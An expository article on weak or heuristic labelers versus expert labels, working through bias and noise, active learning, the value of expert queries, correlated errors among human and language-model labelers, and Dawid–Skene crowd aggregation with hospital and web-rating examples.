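# Biased heuristic labelers and the value of asking an expert

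## Heuristic labelers, experts, bias and noise

A heuristic labeler is a cheap source of labels that may be wrong, such as a hand-written rule, a dictionary, a crowd of volunteers or a language model. Engineers and researchers use one when they have far more items than a qualified person could label. They can still pay an expert to label a small share of the items. How large that share should be, and which items it should include, depends on the kinds of errors in the cheap labels.

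Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, give the example of a medical resident who labels images cheaply but is sometimes wrong, and a physician whose labels are good but expensive. Suppose a hospital wants to train a program to sort lung scans into normal and abnormal. The resident labels all of the scans, and the physician has time to label a few dozen. Here the resident is the *heuristic* and the physician is the *expert*. An *expert query* is a request for the physician's label on one scan, and the *budget* is the total the hospital can spend on labels from both. The heuristic is also called a "weak labeler", and the expert an "oracle" or "strong labeler".

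A label counts as correct if it matches what the physician would say, so no amount of labeling in this scheme can establish whether the physician is right about the patient. Experts' answers are not always consistent. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, mentions distraction, fatigue and items that are hard for anybody as reasons, and Zhang and Chaudhuri allow for inconsistency by treating the physician's label on a scan as a draw from a probability distribution. "Correct" then means the answer the physician would give most often.

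Expert labels are scarce mainly because they are slow to produce. Settles cites an estimate that labeling one minute of recorded speech takes about ten minutes word by word and nearly seven hours by phoneme. Heuristics avoid this slow work. In *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020) used a rule-based recognizer that looks up names in lists, an unsupervised method for finding key phrases in scientific text, and a small dictionary of Greek parts of speech. They warned that a heuristic is likely to have high variance relative to the expert and to be "statistically biased". Variance and bias have different remedies, so they need separate definitions.

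### Errors in a measured quantity

Suppose a physician measures a nodule, a small round spot on the lung, at 20 mm. A resident measures it many times without looking at the earlier readings. The resident's readings average 23 mm, with a standard deviation of 4 mm. The 3 mm difference between the resident's average and the physician's figure is *bias*, and the scatter around 23 mm is *noise*. Course notes from the University of Pennsylvania likewise define an estimator's bias as its expected value minus the true value; here the expert's figure stands in for the true value.

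Write h for one reading by the heuristic, e for the expert's figure and E for an average over repeated readings. Then

E[(h − e)²] = (E[h] − e)² + E[(h − E[h])²]

or in words, mean squared error equals bias squared plus variance. To derive it, split h − e into (h − E[h]) + (E[h] − e) and square the sum. The cross term drops out because h − E[h] averages to zero. For the resident the result is 3² + 4² = 25.

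Averaging n independent readings divides the variance by n but doesn't change the bias, so the error becomes 9 + 16/n, which is 13 for four readings and 10 for sixteen. The error stays above 9 however many readings are averaged, whereas a single measurement by a physician with no bias or noise has zero error.

Whether an error counts as bias or noise depends on what one repeats. A resident who always sets the markers too wide will still do so on the sixteenth reading, so the error is a bias. If the hospital instead asks sixteen residents, their errors may scatter around the physician's figure and largely cancel, as noise does. The errors will not cancel if all sixteen residents learned the same habit from one teacher.

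### Errors in a class label

Nobody can average "normal" and "abnormal", so class labels need a substitute for the mean. Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, uses the most frequent label, which he calls the main prediction. His subject is a learning algorithm trained on many different training sets, but the definitions carry over to a labeler who sees the same item many times. The labeler is biased on an item if the main prediction is wrong, and the variance on that item is the share of labels that depart from the main prediction. (Domingos reserves the word "noise" for variation in the target itself. Here it means the heuristic's own random error, his "variance".)

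With two classes, the chance of a wrong label equals the variance v on an unbiased item and 1 − v on a biased one, so extra variance lowers the error on biased items. If 70% of residents call a scan normal and the physician calls it abnormal, one resident's label is wrong 70% of the time, the majority of three independent residents is wrong 78% of the time, and the majority of eleven is wrong 92% of the time. A coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time. If the physician also calls the scan normal, a majority vote of three cuts the error from 30% to 22%, and a majority vote of eleven cuts it to 8%.

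The usual summary of a labeler's errors does not separate the two cases. A *confusion matrix* gives, for each true class, how often a labeler assigns each label. Here is one for an invented resident and 1,000 scans:

| Physician's label | Resident: normal | Resident: abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (900 scans) | 855 | 45 |
| Abnormal (100 scans) | 30 | 70 |

Two different residents could produce the 30 missed scans. One has lapses of attention and a 30% chance of missing each abnormal scan. The other never recognizes faint nodules, which appear in 30 of the 100 abnormal scans. If each resident looked at every abnormal scan three times, independently, and the majority label were used, the first would miss about 22 scans and the second would still miss the same 30. For class labels, then, a labeler is noisy if its most frequent label on each item is still correct, and biased if that label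 is wrong throughout some group of items.

The word "group" matters for rules and dictionaries, which always give the same item the same label. Their variance on any single item is therefore zero, and by Domingos's definition all their errors are bias. But a classifier learns from many similar items. If a rule mislabels one scan in ten and the mislabeled scans have nothing in common, most scans of any given kind still get the correct label, and the errors act as noise in training. If the rule mislabels every scan with a faint nodule, a classifier trained on its output will learn the mistake.

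Language models can make both random and systematic errors. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) classify the variation that appears when a model samples its output as random error. Their examples of systematic error include scores that run higher than human annotators' and worse labels for particular demographic groups. They also show that random error can do more harm than bias. In a simulated regression of students' performance on how specific their study goals were, the true slope was 0.50. Raising every goal score by one point left the estimated slope at 0.49, the same as with perfect scores, while random error in the scores shrank it to 0.29. They built the data to display this effect, so the size of the drop means little, but its direction is a standard result in statistics. The result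 for bias would have been different if the shift in scores had varied from one group of students to another.

Random labeling errors can also bias a count. If a labeler errs at random on 10% of 1,000 scans, of which 100 are abnormal, then about 90 of the abnormal scans and 90 of the normal ones are labeled "abnormal", for a total of 180 instead of 100. This happens even though each scan is more likely to be labeled correctly than not. Labeling the same scans repeatedly and taking the most common label for each would correct the count, but labeling more scans once each would not.

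Statistical bias does not imply prejudice, because the definition covers only the size and pattern of the error, whatever its cause. In everyday speech, as John D. Cook observed in *Biased estimators* (2008), "bias" is close to a synonym for self-serving dishonesty, and the technical sense need not match it. The resident who cannot see faint nodules is honest but statistically biased. Prejudice can cause statistical bias, however, and the worse labels that Fang and colleagues describe for some demographic groups may be a concern on both counts.

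### Choosing the items to label

If the physician can label only a few dozen scans, the choice of scans matters. In *active learning*, a branch of machine learning, the algorithm selects the items to be labeled. The simplest form is *uncertainty sampling*, in which the program trains a model on the labels it has, finds the item the model is least certain about, obtains its label and trains again. With two classes, the least certain item is the one with a predicted probability closest to one half.

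Settles compares random selection with uncertainty sampling on 400 artificial points in two overlapping clusters. A model trained on 30 labels reached 70% accuracy with random selection and 90% with uncertainty sampling. On a real task, telling newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey, the gap after 30 labels was narrower, with 73% for random selection and 81% for uncertainty sampling. Settles also cites work in which active learning needed more labels than random selection.

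Another approach keeps track of many classifiers at once. Suppose that the physician calls a scan abnormal whenever its nodule exceeds some cut-off diameter, and the program has to find the cut-off. Once the physician has called a 4 mm nodule normal and a 10 mm nodule abnormal, every cut-off between 4 and 10 mm remains possible, and each defines a *candidate classifier*. The candidates all label a 3 mm nodule normal and a 12 mm nodule abnormal, so the program can fill in those labels without asking. They give different labels to nodules between 4 and 10 mm, and the scans on which they differ form the *disagreement region*. A query in the middle of the region halves it. With 1,000 scans in order of diameter, about ten queries locate the cut-off. Settles states that, in general, reaching an error rate of ε on this problem takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ε with random labeling and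 to log(1/ε) with this kind of search.

A cut-off rarely separates real data perfectly, so a single contradictory label should not eliminate a good classifier. The method that Zhang and Chaudhuri build on therefore retains every classifier whose error on the labeled data is close to the lowest found. The best classifier is among those retained with high probability.

Suppose the resident now answers the queries, using a cut-off of 9 mm when the physician's is 6 mm. After about ten queries, the search ends at 9 mm with an empty disagreement region, and any further labels from the resident confirm the result. Every scan with a nodule between 6 and 9 mm is permanently mislabeled. A method is *consistent* if its error approaches the best achievable error as the data grow. This search is not consistent when error is measured against the physician's labels. A resident who has the correct cut-off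 but makes a random mistake on one scan in ten does much less harm, because the program can ask each question several times and take the majority answer.

Active learning introduces *sampling bias* even when every label comes from the physician, because the selected scans are mostly doubtful ones and do not represent the hospital's scans as a whole. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, point out that the average error on such a selection does not estimate the average error in the population, and that a model trained to minimize it may lose the guarantee of consistency. They correct for this by weighting each item according to its probability of selection. The correction improved linear regression, but with neural networks it could have no effect or even make results worse. The weights would not correct a heuristic's bias, which lies in the labels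 rather than in the choice of items.

### Who disagrees with whom

In this literature, "disagreement" refers to at least three different comparisons. Candidate classifiers disagree about a scan when the labels collected so far don't determine its class. Heuristic labelers disagree with each other when, for example, two residents call a scan normal and a third calls it abnormal. A heuristic labeler disagrees with the expert when a resident gives a label that the physician would reject.

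Disagreements among labelers, among candidate classifiers, and between labelers and the expert often occur separately. Three residents who trained under the same teacher may all overlook the same faint nodule. The residents then agree, and a program trained on their labels may have no candidate classifiers left that disagree, yet the physician would object. On a difficult scan, one resident may disagree with two others who are right, and the physician would agree with the majority. In query by committee, as Settles describes it, the committee consists of several models trained on the same labeled data, and the program selects the items on which they differ most. This approximates the disagreement region when there are too many candidate classifiers to list, but it does not provide a second opinion on the labels themselves.

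Disagreement between the heuristic and the expert is the kind that lowers the hospital's accuracy, and observing it requires paying for an expert query. Zhang and Chaudhuri train a second classifier to predict where this disagreement will occur. Brantley and colleagues address the further difficulty that errors in unchecked heuristic labels go undetected.

The hospital has to decide when the next unit of its budget is better spent on the expert than on the heuristic. Suppose one label from the physician costs as much as twenty from the resident. For that sum, the hospital can have the resident label twenty new scans or take second and third looks at old ones, or it can ask the physician for a single label. Repeat looks are useful if the resident's errors are noise, but close to worthless on scans where they are bias. Methods designed for one kind of error can also be inefficient on the other.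 Zhang and Chaudhuri say their own algorithm is meant for a biased heuristic and performs below the optimum when the heuristic's labels are random corruptions of the expert's.

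## What one expert label is worth: a calculation

The *value of information* is the amount by which a piece of information is expected to reduce loss, minus its price, so loss and price must be in the same unit. Suppose the resident and the physician are measuring 100 lung nodules. The loss is the total squared error in mm², and the hospital counts each mm² as one dollar.

Write t for the true size of a nodule and h for one of the resident's readings. Then

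h = t + b + n

where b is a bias that is the same for all 100 nodules and n is noise, drawn afresh for every reading, including a second reading of the same nodule. The physician's measurement is exactly t. The hospital doesn't know b. It treats b as a draw from a distribution with mean zero, as if it had picked the resident at random from a pool of residents with different habits.

We also assume the hospital knows nothing else about the sizes of the nodules. If it knew that such nodules average 12 mm, it could compare that figure with the resident's average and estimate b without asking the physician.

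A noisy resident has no bias and a noise variance of 4. A biased resident has a bias variance of 3 and a noise variance of 1. Each has an expected squared error of 4 per nodule, or 400 in total.

### The effect of an expert label on unchecked items

With the noisy resident, the physician's measurement replaces one faulty reading with the truth and removes 4 units of expected loss. It gives no information about the other 99 nodules. Each further measurement also removes 4 units.

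With the biased resident, the difference between the two figures for the checked nodule equals b + n, so it is evidence about b and therefore about every other reading. The improvement in the unchecked items is the *carry-over* of the expert label. The hospital should not subtract the whole difference from the other readings, because some of it is noise. Bias accounts for three of the four units of variance, so the best estimate of b is three quarters of the difference. If the resident reads 23 mm and the physician 20 mm, the hospital subtracts 2.25 mm from the other 99 readings. (This is the best correction of any kind if bias and noise follow normal distributions, and the best linear one otherwise.)

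The check reduces the variance of the unknown bias from 3 to 0.75. Expected squared error therefore falls by 2.25 units on each of the 99 unchecked nodules, or about 223 in total. It also falls by 4 units on the checked nodule, for a total reduction of about 227.

After k checks, the variance of what remains unknown about b is 3/(1 + 3k), and the expected total loss is

L(k) = (100 − k) × (1 + 3/(1 + 3k))

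| Expert labels | Loss, noisy resident | Removed by the last label | Loss, biased resident | Removed by the last label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | – | 400 | – |
| 1 | 396 | 4 | 173 | 227 |
| 2 | 392 | 4 | 140 | 33 |
| 3 | 388 | 4 | 126 | 14 |
| 4 | 384 | 4 | 118 | 8 |
| 5 | 380 | 4 | 113 | 5 |

The benefit shrinks quickly because the hospital has to learn b only once. From the sixth check on, checking the biased resident removes less error than checking the noisy resident. After many checks, each further check removes about 1 unit, the noise in the one reading it replaces.

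### Expert labels against repeated readings

Suppose a reading by the resident costs 50 cents and a measurement by the physician costs $10, the same 20-to-1 ratio as before. For $10, the hospital can have the resident read 20 different nodules a second time and average the two readings of each.

For the noisy resident, averaging two readings reduces the expected error on a nodule from 4 units to 2, so the 20 readings remove 40 units. After subtracting their price, they are worth $30. An expert label removes 4 units and is worth −$6, so the hospital should never buy one.

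For the biased resident, a second reading halves the noise from 1 to 0.5 but doesn't affect the bias. The 20 readings remove 10 units of loss, which just covers their cost. After subtracting their price, the first three expert labels are worth $217, $23 and $4, and the fourth loses $2. If the hospital spent $50 on second readings, the loss would fall to 200 for the noisy resident and 350 for the biased one. Spending the same money on five expert labels would reduce the loss to 380 for the noisy resident and 113 for the biased one.

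An even better second purchase for the biased resident is more readings of the nodule that the physician has already measured. Because that nodule's true size is known, each new reading is another measurement of the bias b. Twenty readings reduce the variance of b from 0.75 to about 0.05 and the total loss from 173 to 104, about twice the reduction that a second expert label achieves for the same price. Without the physician's measurement, the same 20 readings would have reduced the loss by less than 1 unit.

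So the value of a purchase can depend on what the hospital already has. The expert label alone removes 227 units and the 20 readings alone remove 1, but together they remove 296. *The value of information from multiple sources of uncertainty in decision analysis* (1989) notes that analysts normally value information about one source of uncertainty at a time, although a decision maker may have to choose among sets of sources. The trick of rereading the measured nodule also depends heavily on b being the same for every nodule. If the resident's bias differs somewhat between nodules, rereading one mostly reveals the bias on that nodule, so checking several different nodules is safer.

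### The ceiling on repetition

Second readings do so little for the biased resident because their errors are correlated. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. When every pair of errors has the same correlation r, n readings are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

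independent readings. As n grows, this approaches 1/r. For the biased resident r is 3/4, the share of the error variance that two readings of the same nodule have in common. Two readings are then worth 1.14 independent ones and ten are worth 1.29. No number of readings is worth more than 4/3.

Unlimited rereading of all 100 nodules would reduce the total loss from 400 to 300. Clemen and Winkler note that the value of adding more dependent sources can level off well below the expected value of perfect information. Here, before subtracting any price, that limit is 100, while perfect information is worth 400. A single expert label reduces the loss by 227, more than twice as much as unlimited rereading.

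Asking more people helps only as far as their errors differ. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, summarize Clemen and Winkler's result as showing that one more correlated expert usually adds very little. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling. Those figures shouldn't be used directly as r in the formula, because r is the correlation between experts' errors, not their opinions. Two experts who were always right would agree perfectly without sharing any error, so a high correlation between opinions may partly come from both being right. Measuring errors requires some items with trusted answers.

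Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made that measurement for language models that judge which of two responses is better. Ten judges, built from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91 to 93% of the time on one test set, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only about 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues caution that this effective number describes the loss of independent information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The three strong models together did better than the ten weaker ones because each was much more accurate.

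Repeated answers from a single model can add even less. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models to estimate quantities that nobody can look up directly, and scored the logarithm of each estimate. Two answers by the same model to the same question had errors with a correlation of about 0.91, so thirty answers were worth 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced a single answer's error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased and independent on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and ran without extended reasoning, so the figures may not hold for stronger systems.

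Debate made the models agree more without making them much more accurate. In teams of five, three rounds of debate cut the spread of the answers by 93% but barely changed the error common to all of a model's answers to a question.

### Bias in an unknown part of the data

The biased resident was wrong on every nodule in the same way, so checking any one of them could reveal the problem. Now suppose a resident sorts 1,000 scans into normal and abnormal and gets 900 right. The other 100 share a feature that nobody at the hospital has noticed, and the resident mislabels every scan that has it.

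Rereading cannot identify these scans, just as a resident who never recognizes faint nodules will miss them again on a second reading. Several labelers can also agree on a wrong answer even if they share only part of their error. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the whole panel is wrong on about one item in twenty million. If the hidden variables behind their answers have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to about one item in 66, and the votes on those items look the same as the votes on items that everyone gets right.

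Random expert checks can find the mislabeled scans, but a small number may miss them all. Each check has a 90% chance of landing on a scan that the resident labeled correctly, so 20 checks have a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of finding no errors. It takes about 29 checks to bring that chance below 5% and about 44 to bring it below 1%.

On average, 20 checks find two of the 100 mislabeled scans. The value of those two labels depends on whether the other 98 scans share the same error and whether the hospital can identify them. If both scans show faint nodules and a program can measure faintness, the hospital may be able to correct nearly all 100. But if the hospital cannot see what the two scans have in common, the physician has corrected only two labels out of 1,000.

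### Known bias and unpredictable bias

If the hospital already knows b, it can subtract b from every reading. This reduces the loss from 400 to 100 without any expert queries, and an expert label then removes only 1 unit. Likewise, if crowd workers are known to swap two labels, the hospital can swap them back. An expert query is useful for learning the bias, so its value depends on how uncertain the hospital is about the bias. A large bias that the hospital already knows is no reason to buy a query.

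At the other extreme, each nodule has its own bias, with a variance of 3 as before, independent of the bias on the others. The resident still makes the same mistake at every reading of a given nodule, so the ceiling of 4/3 still applies to repeated readings. But the physician's measurement of one nodule now provides no information about the others. An expert label removes 4 units, the same as for the noisy resident, while second readings of 20 different nodules remove 10 in total.

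Second readings of all 100 nodules would therefore be the better purchase and would bring the loss to 350. After that, the hospital could spend $10 on third readings of 20 nodules, which would remove 3.3 units of loss, or on one expert label, which would remove 3.5. Either would cost more than the correction is worth, so the hospital would have to stop there or overpay.

In intermediate cases, part of the bias is shared and part is specific to each item. The carry-over is then proportional to the square of the shared variance. If 1.5 of the 3 units of bias variance are common to all nodules, the first expert label improves the 99 unchecked readings by about 56 units in total, a quarter of the 223 units when all the bias is shared.

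The estimation questions that Fortuna and Bertalanič used are close to the case of unpredictable bias. Most of the models overestimated on average, a shared error that can be estimated from correct answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a straight line from each model's estimates to the true values on nine tenths of the 529 questions, then applied it to the remaining tenth. This removed the average bias but barely changed how much the error varied from question to question. The error of a single answer fell by a median of 2.7%, and by 11.8% for the model that improved most. About 476 correct answers therefore did very little to improve the estimates on the remaining questions.

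The paper's correction used only the size of the model's estimate, and two questions with the same estimate can have very different true answers. A correction that used more information about each question might have done better. Whether a bias counts as unpredictable depends partly on what the person correcting it can observe.

### An expert who is also biased

So far the physician's measurement has been exact. Suppose instead that the physician reads every nodule 2 mm too large, and the hospital keeps treating those readings as the truth. After one check on the biased resident, the hospital still subtracts three quarters of the difference from the resident's other readings. This moves them toward the physician's figures and away from the true sizes.

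If the physician is off by 2 mm, the harm of one check exactly cancels its benefit, and the expected loss measured against the true sizes stays at 400. It rises to 436 with two checks and 452 with three, because the hospital becomes more confident in a wrong correction. The hospital's own calculation, which assumes the physician is exact, gives 173, 140 and 126 for one, two and three checks. The carry-over to unchecked items that makes an expert label so valuable also spreads the expert's bias to them.

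The physician may instead have trained the resident, and both may have the same habit. Their readings would then differ only by noise, and the resident would appear unbiased in the checks. The hospital would make almost no correction and be wrongly reassured.

This counts as error only if the hospital wants to know something beyond the physician's labels, such as the actual size of the nodule. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, study this gap between the labels one can obtain and the quantity one cares about. They call it *label bias* when the labels match that quantity more often for one group of people than for another.

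Their first experiment used US census records from 1994 that state whether a person earned more than $50,000. They treated income as a proxy for something like skill, and simulated that target by changing some women's labels from low to high until women and men had the same share of high labels. A program then collected up to 200 income labels, using a method that aims for accuracy and equal treatment of the sexes. As it collected more, the gap in accuracy between men and women shrank on the income labels but widened on the simulated target. Women had seemed to be the better-served group when judged by the income labels, but they were the worse-served group on the simulated target.

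The second experiment used 1,471 Twitter posts that 170 crowd workers had labeled as offensive or not. For each post, Li and colleagues took the label of the worker whose errors fell most heavily on posts in African American English. As a program acquired these labels, the gap in accuracy between posts in African American English and other posts seemed to close. But the gap grew when measured against an earlier set of labels from workers who were told to consider the context.

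Li and colleagues also compared five ways of choosing which items to label. In the census experiment, uncertainty sampling was the fairest of the five when measured against the purchased labels, but the least fair when measured against the simulated target. A hospital that tests its program on more labels from the same physician could be misled in the same way, because those labels would contain the bias that the test is supposed to detect.

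The two experiments show that this reversal can happen, but they are weak evidence about how often it does. Li and colleagues constructed the target in the census data, and in the Twitter data they selected the workers to represent a worst case. The reference labels for the Twitter posts also came from crowd workers and may have had some of the same bias.

Biased answers can also lead to poor choices of which items to ask about. In *Active learning with human heuristics*, Ravichandran, Sudarsanam and colleagues (2024) replaced the expert with two simple decision rules that psychologists use as models of human judgment. One is a short tree that checks up to three attributes in order and can stop after any of them. The other counts how many attributes favor a class and compares the count with a threshold. They tested both rules on 15 datasets, mostly medical, and compared several query-selection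 methods with random selection.

In the paper's logistic regression results, uncertainty sampling with true labels gave higher accuracy than random selection on 14 of the 15 datasets. With labels from the decision rules, it did worse than random selection in 10 of 30 comparisons. Label quality mattered much more than the selection method on data about contraceptive use, where average accuracy over the whole run was 67% with true labels and uncertain items, 65% with true labels and random items, and 57% with the tree's labels and uncertain items.

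One reason may be that the labeler is often wrong on uncertain items. Ravichandran and colleagues found that the two rules made more mistakes on items with middling values of the important attributes. They therefore proposed a method that prioritizes uncertain items far from the bulk of the data. They report in the abstract an "overall improvement of 87%" over the best of the other methods, but the method's area under the accuracy curve exceeds uncertainty sampling's by less than 4% on every dataset.

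A more basic limitation, which Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge, is that the study doesn't test whether real experts label items the way these rules do. And a method that avoids the items an expert is likely to get wrong will obtain more accurate labels, but it will leave the program with few labels on those items.

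## Crowd workers whose errors can be reversed

In the nodule example, the hospital could subtract a bias once it knew the size of the bias. The equivalent for class labels is to translate a worker's labels back into the right ones, which works only if the worker's labels depend on the right answer.

In *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis describes a project for AdSafe, a company that keeps brands' advertisements off unsuitable web pages and needed a large number of web sites rated from "general audience" to "porn". An undergraduate intern rated 200 sites an hour for $15. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks, rated 2,500 an hour for $12, or about a sixteenth of the price per site. But one worker rated more than 99% of the porn sites "general audience". Checking every rating would have defeated the purpose because, as Wang, Ipeirotis and Provost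 point out in *Cost-effective quality assurance in crowd labeling*, verifying work often takes as much effort as doing it.

### From a confusion matrix to an expected cost

Wang and colleagues give the example of two workers who sort web sites into "adult" and "general", with half of the sites in each class. Worker A always gives the opposite of the right label, and worker B calls every site general. A is wrong 100% of the time and B 50% of the time, so an employer who went by error rates would dismiss A and keep B. Yet reversing A's labels would give the right class for every site, while B's labels don't help tell the two classes apart.

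A better measure starts from the worker's confusion matrix. Write π_k for the share of sites in class k, and C_kl for the chance that the worker gives label l to a site of class k. By Bayes' rule, once the worker has given label l,

P(class k | label l) = π_k C_kl / Σ_j π_j C_jl

The resulting list of probabilities, one for each class, is a *soft label*. If every mistake costs 1, Ipeirotis's expected cost of a soft label with probabilities p_k is 1 − Σ p_k². This is the chance of a mistake if the employer picks a class at random with those probabilities. A worker's expected cost is the average of this cost over all the labels the worker gives.

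| Worker | Error rate | Soft label when the worker says "general" | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, always opposite | 100% | adult 100% | 0 |
| B, always "general" | 50% | adult 50%, general 50% | 0.5 |
| C, wrong on 80% of each class | 80% | adult 80%, general 20% | 0.32 |
| D, wrong on 20% of each class | 20% | adult 20%, general 80% | 0.32 |

A's errors are reversible, B's are irreversible, and C's are partly reversible. Swapping C's two labels leaves an error rate of 20%, which makes C exactly as useful as D.

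Ipeirotis gives a less tidy example with four classes, where the worker is AdSafe's chief executive. The sites are 85% G (general audience), 5% P (parental guidance), 5% R (restricted) and 5% X (porn). The chief executive is stricter than the standard and rates 80% of the G sites P and all of the P sites R. That makes the chief executive wrong on 73% of sites, while a spammer who rates everything G is wrong on 15%.

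But when the chief executive says G or P, the site is always G, and X always means X. Only R is ambiguous, because half of the sites with that rating are really P. These make up 10% of all sites and have an expected cost of 0.5 each, so the average cost is 0.05 per site, against 0.27 for the spammer. If AdSafe replaced each rating with the most likely class, the chief executive's error rate would fall from 73% to 5%, while the spammer's would stay at 15%. (Had AdSafe adopted the chief executive's standard as its own, the chief executive would have been the expert, and workers who followed the usual standard would have been biased.)

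Soft labels also preserve evidence that is too weak to settle a question alone. Suppose 85% of sites are general and 15% adult, and worker D calls a site adult. The chance that it is adult rises only to 41%, so the best guess is still "general". If a second worker like D independently says "adult", the chance rises to 74%. Judged by single decisions, D is no better than a spammer, but two such workers can change the answer. Ipeirotis therefore advises against blocking everyone below a threshold and suggests paying imperfect workers less, according to how many of them it would take to reach the required quality. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models that act as judges. With a fixed number of trusted labels, calibrating the whole panel usually worked better than using the labels to rank the judges and drop the least accurate.

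### Estimating confusion matrices from agreement

An employer with enough expert labels can fill in each worker's confusion matrix by counting. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the matrices without any. They were concerned with errors in patient records for which nobody had the true answer. For web sites that several workers have labeled, the method runs as follows:

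1. Take the majority vote on each site as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each worker's labels with the provisional answers to estimate the worker's confusion matrix, and count the answers to estimate the share of each class.
3. Compute a new soft label for each site. The probability of class k is proportional to π_k multiplied by the chance, for each worker in turn, of giving the observed label to a site of class k.
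4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the soft labels as the provisional answers, until the estimates stop changing.

Multiplying the chances in step 3 assumes that the workers' errors are independent given the true class. If two workers each miss 20% of adult sites, independence implies that both miss the same 4%. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model "a simplified version of reality" that has nevertheless proved very useful. The assumption is less likely to hold for language models because they share training data and design, as *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes.

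A small case shows why agreement contains information about accuracy. Suppose three workers are right on 90%, 80% and 70% of sites, whatever the class. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of sites. The first and third agree on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. For a worker with accuracy a, define w = 2a − 1, so that w is 1 for a perfect worker, 0 for a coin toss and −1 for worker A. Independence implies that

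w₁w₂ = 2 × (agreement between workers 1 and 2) − 1

and likewise for the other pairs. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives w₁² = 0.64, so w₁ is 0.8 or −0.8.

The first worker is therefore right on either 90% or 10% of sites. Three workers with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with each other as often as these three do.

### Finding out whether most workers are reversed

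Suppose seven of ten workers always give the opposite label, perhaps because they misread which button meant "adult", and the other three are always right. A majority vote is then wrong on every site. Dawid and Skene's method starts from that vote, so it rates the seven as perfect and the three as reversed, and it stops there, assigning 100% probability to the wrong label for every site. More labels from the same workers will confirm the result. The independence assumption still holds, since each worker follows a fixed rule.

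Guarantees for such methods exclude the possibility by assumption. *Snorkel* (2017), which treats hand-written labeling rules like crowd workers, cites an upper bound on the error rate of the combined labels. When n workers label every item, the bound is

exp(−2n(ā − ½)²)

where ā is their average accuracy. For 50 workers with an average accuracy of 70%, it is 1.8%. Because of the square, the formula gives the same figure for an average accuracy of 30%, but the bound holds only if ā is above one half.

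One expert label would reveal that the seven workers are reversed. If workers are less consistent, the employer needs a few more expert labels. Suppose that the crowd's combined labels for 1,000 sites are wrong on 100 sites if the crowd has the classes the right way round and on 900 if it has them reversed, and that the employer thinks there is a 10% chance they are reversed. The expected number of wrong labels is 180. An expert then labels five random sites, and the employer swaps all the crowd's labels if the expert disagrees with at least three of them. This rule leaves the classes reversed less than 1% of the time, and the expected number of wrong labels falls to about 107. If the employer had already been sure that the crowd was not reversed, five random checks would have corrected half a label on average.

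If an expert label costs as much as sixteen crowd labels, the five checks cost as much as 80 crowd labels, which is less than 1% of the cost of having ten workers label 1,000 sites. The checks are so effective because most of the estimation comes from the workers' agreement, and the expert only has to establish which group of sites is which class. The employer may also be able to establish this without an expert. For example, if about 85% of web sites are general and the crowd labels 85% of them adult, the labels are obviously reversed.

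Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi (2016), in *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison*, aggregate crowd labels with a method that scores workers on a few expert-labeled items. Its second version flips the labels of workers who appear to be malicious, where most other methods would discard them. They report that their methods work well even when a large proportion of the workers are low quality.

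When there are only two labelers, expert labels help determine w₁ and w₂ individually as well as settle the orientation, because the labelers' single rate of agreement gives only the product w₁w₂. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to two language models that classified code comments. The study used 400 human annotations to set the starting values for the class shares and confusion matrices. It also used a prior assumption that each model is right more often than wrong, which would be unhelpful if a model had two categories swapped.

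### Tests on simulated and real crowds

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared ways of combining labels on 1,500 simulated items, split equally between two classes. Of the 12 simulated workers, five were 85 to 97% accurate, five were 58 to 72% accurate, and two "adversarial" ones were 35 to 50% accurate. Dawid and Skene's method was six to seven percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. This advantage shrank to 3.0 to 3.5 points without the adversarial workers, and grew to 8.7 to 10.8 points when workers missed positives more often than they raised false alarms.

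The method also beat a simpler rule that raised a worker's weight after each agreement with the consensus, up to a cap. Under that rule, the median good worker and the median mediocre worker both ended at the cap, because anyone who agrees with the consensus more often than not eventually reaches it.

The simulation is a favorable test because most of the workers were right more often than wrong, which made the majority vote a sound starting point. The adversarial workers were close to guessing, and reversing the labels of even the worst possible one would have given only 65% accuracy. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about workers who are wrong far more often than right, and none about a crowd in which they are the majority.

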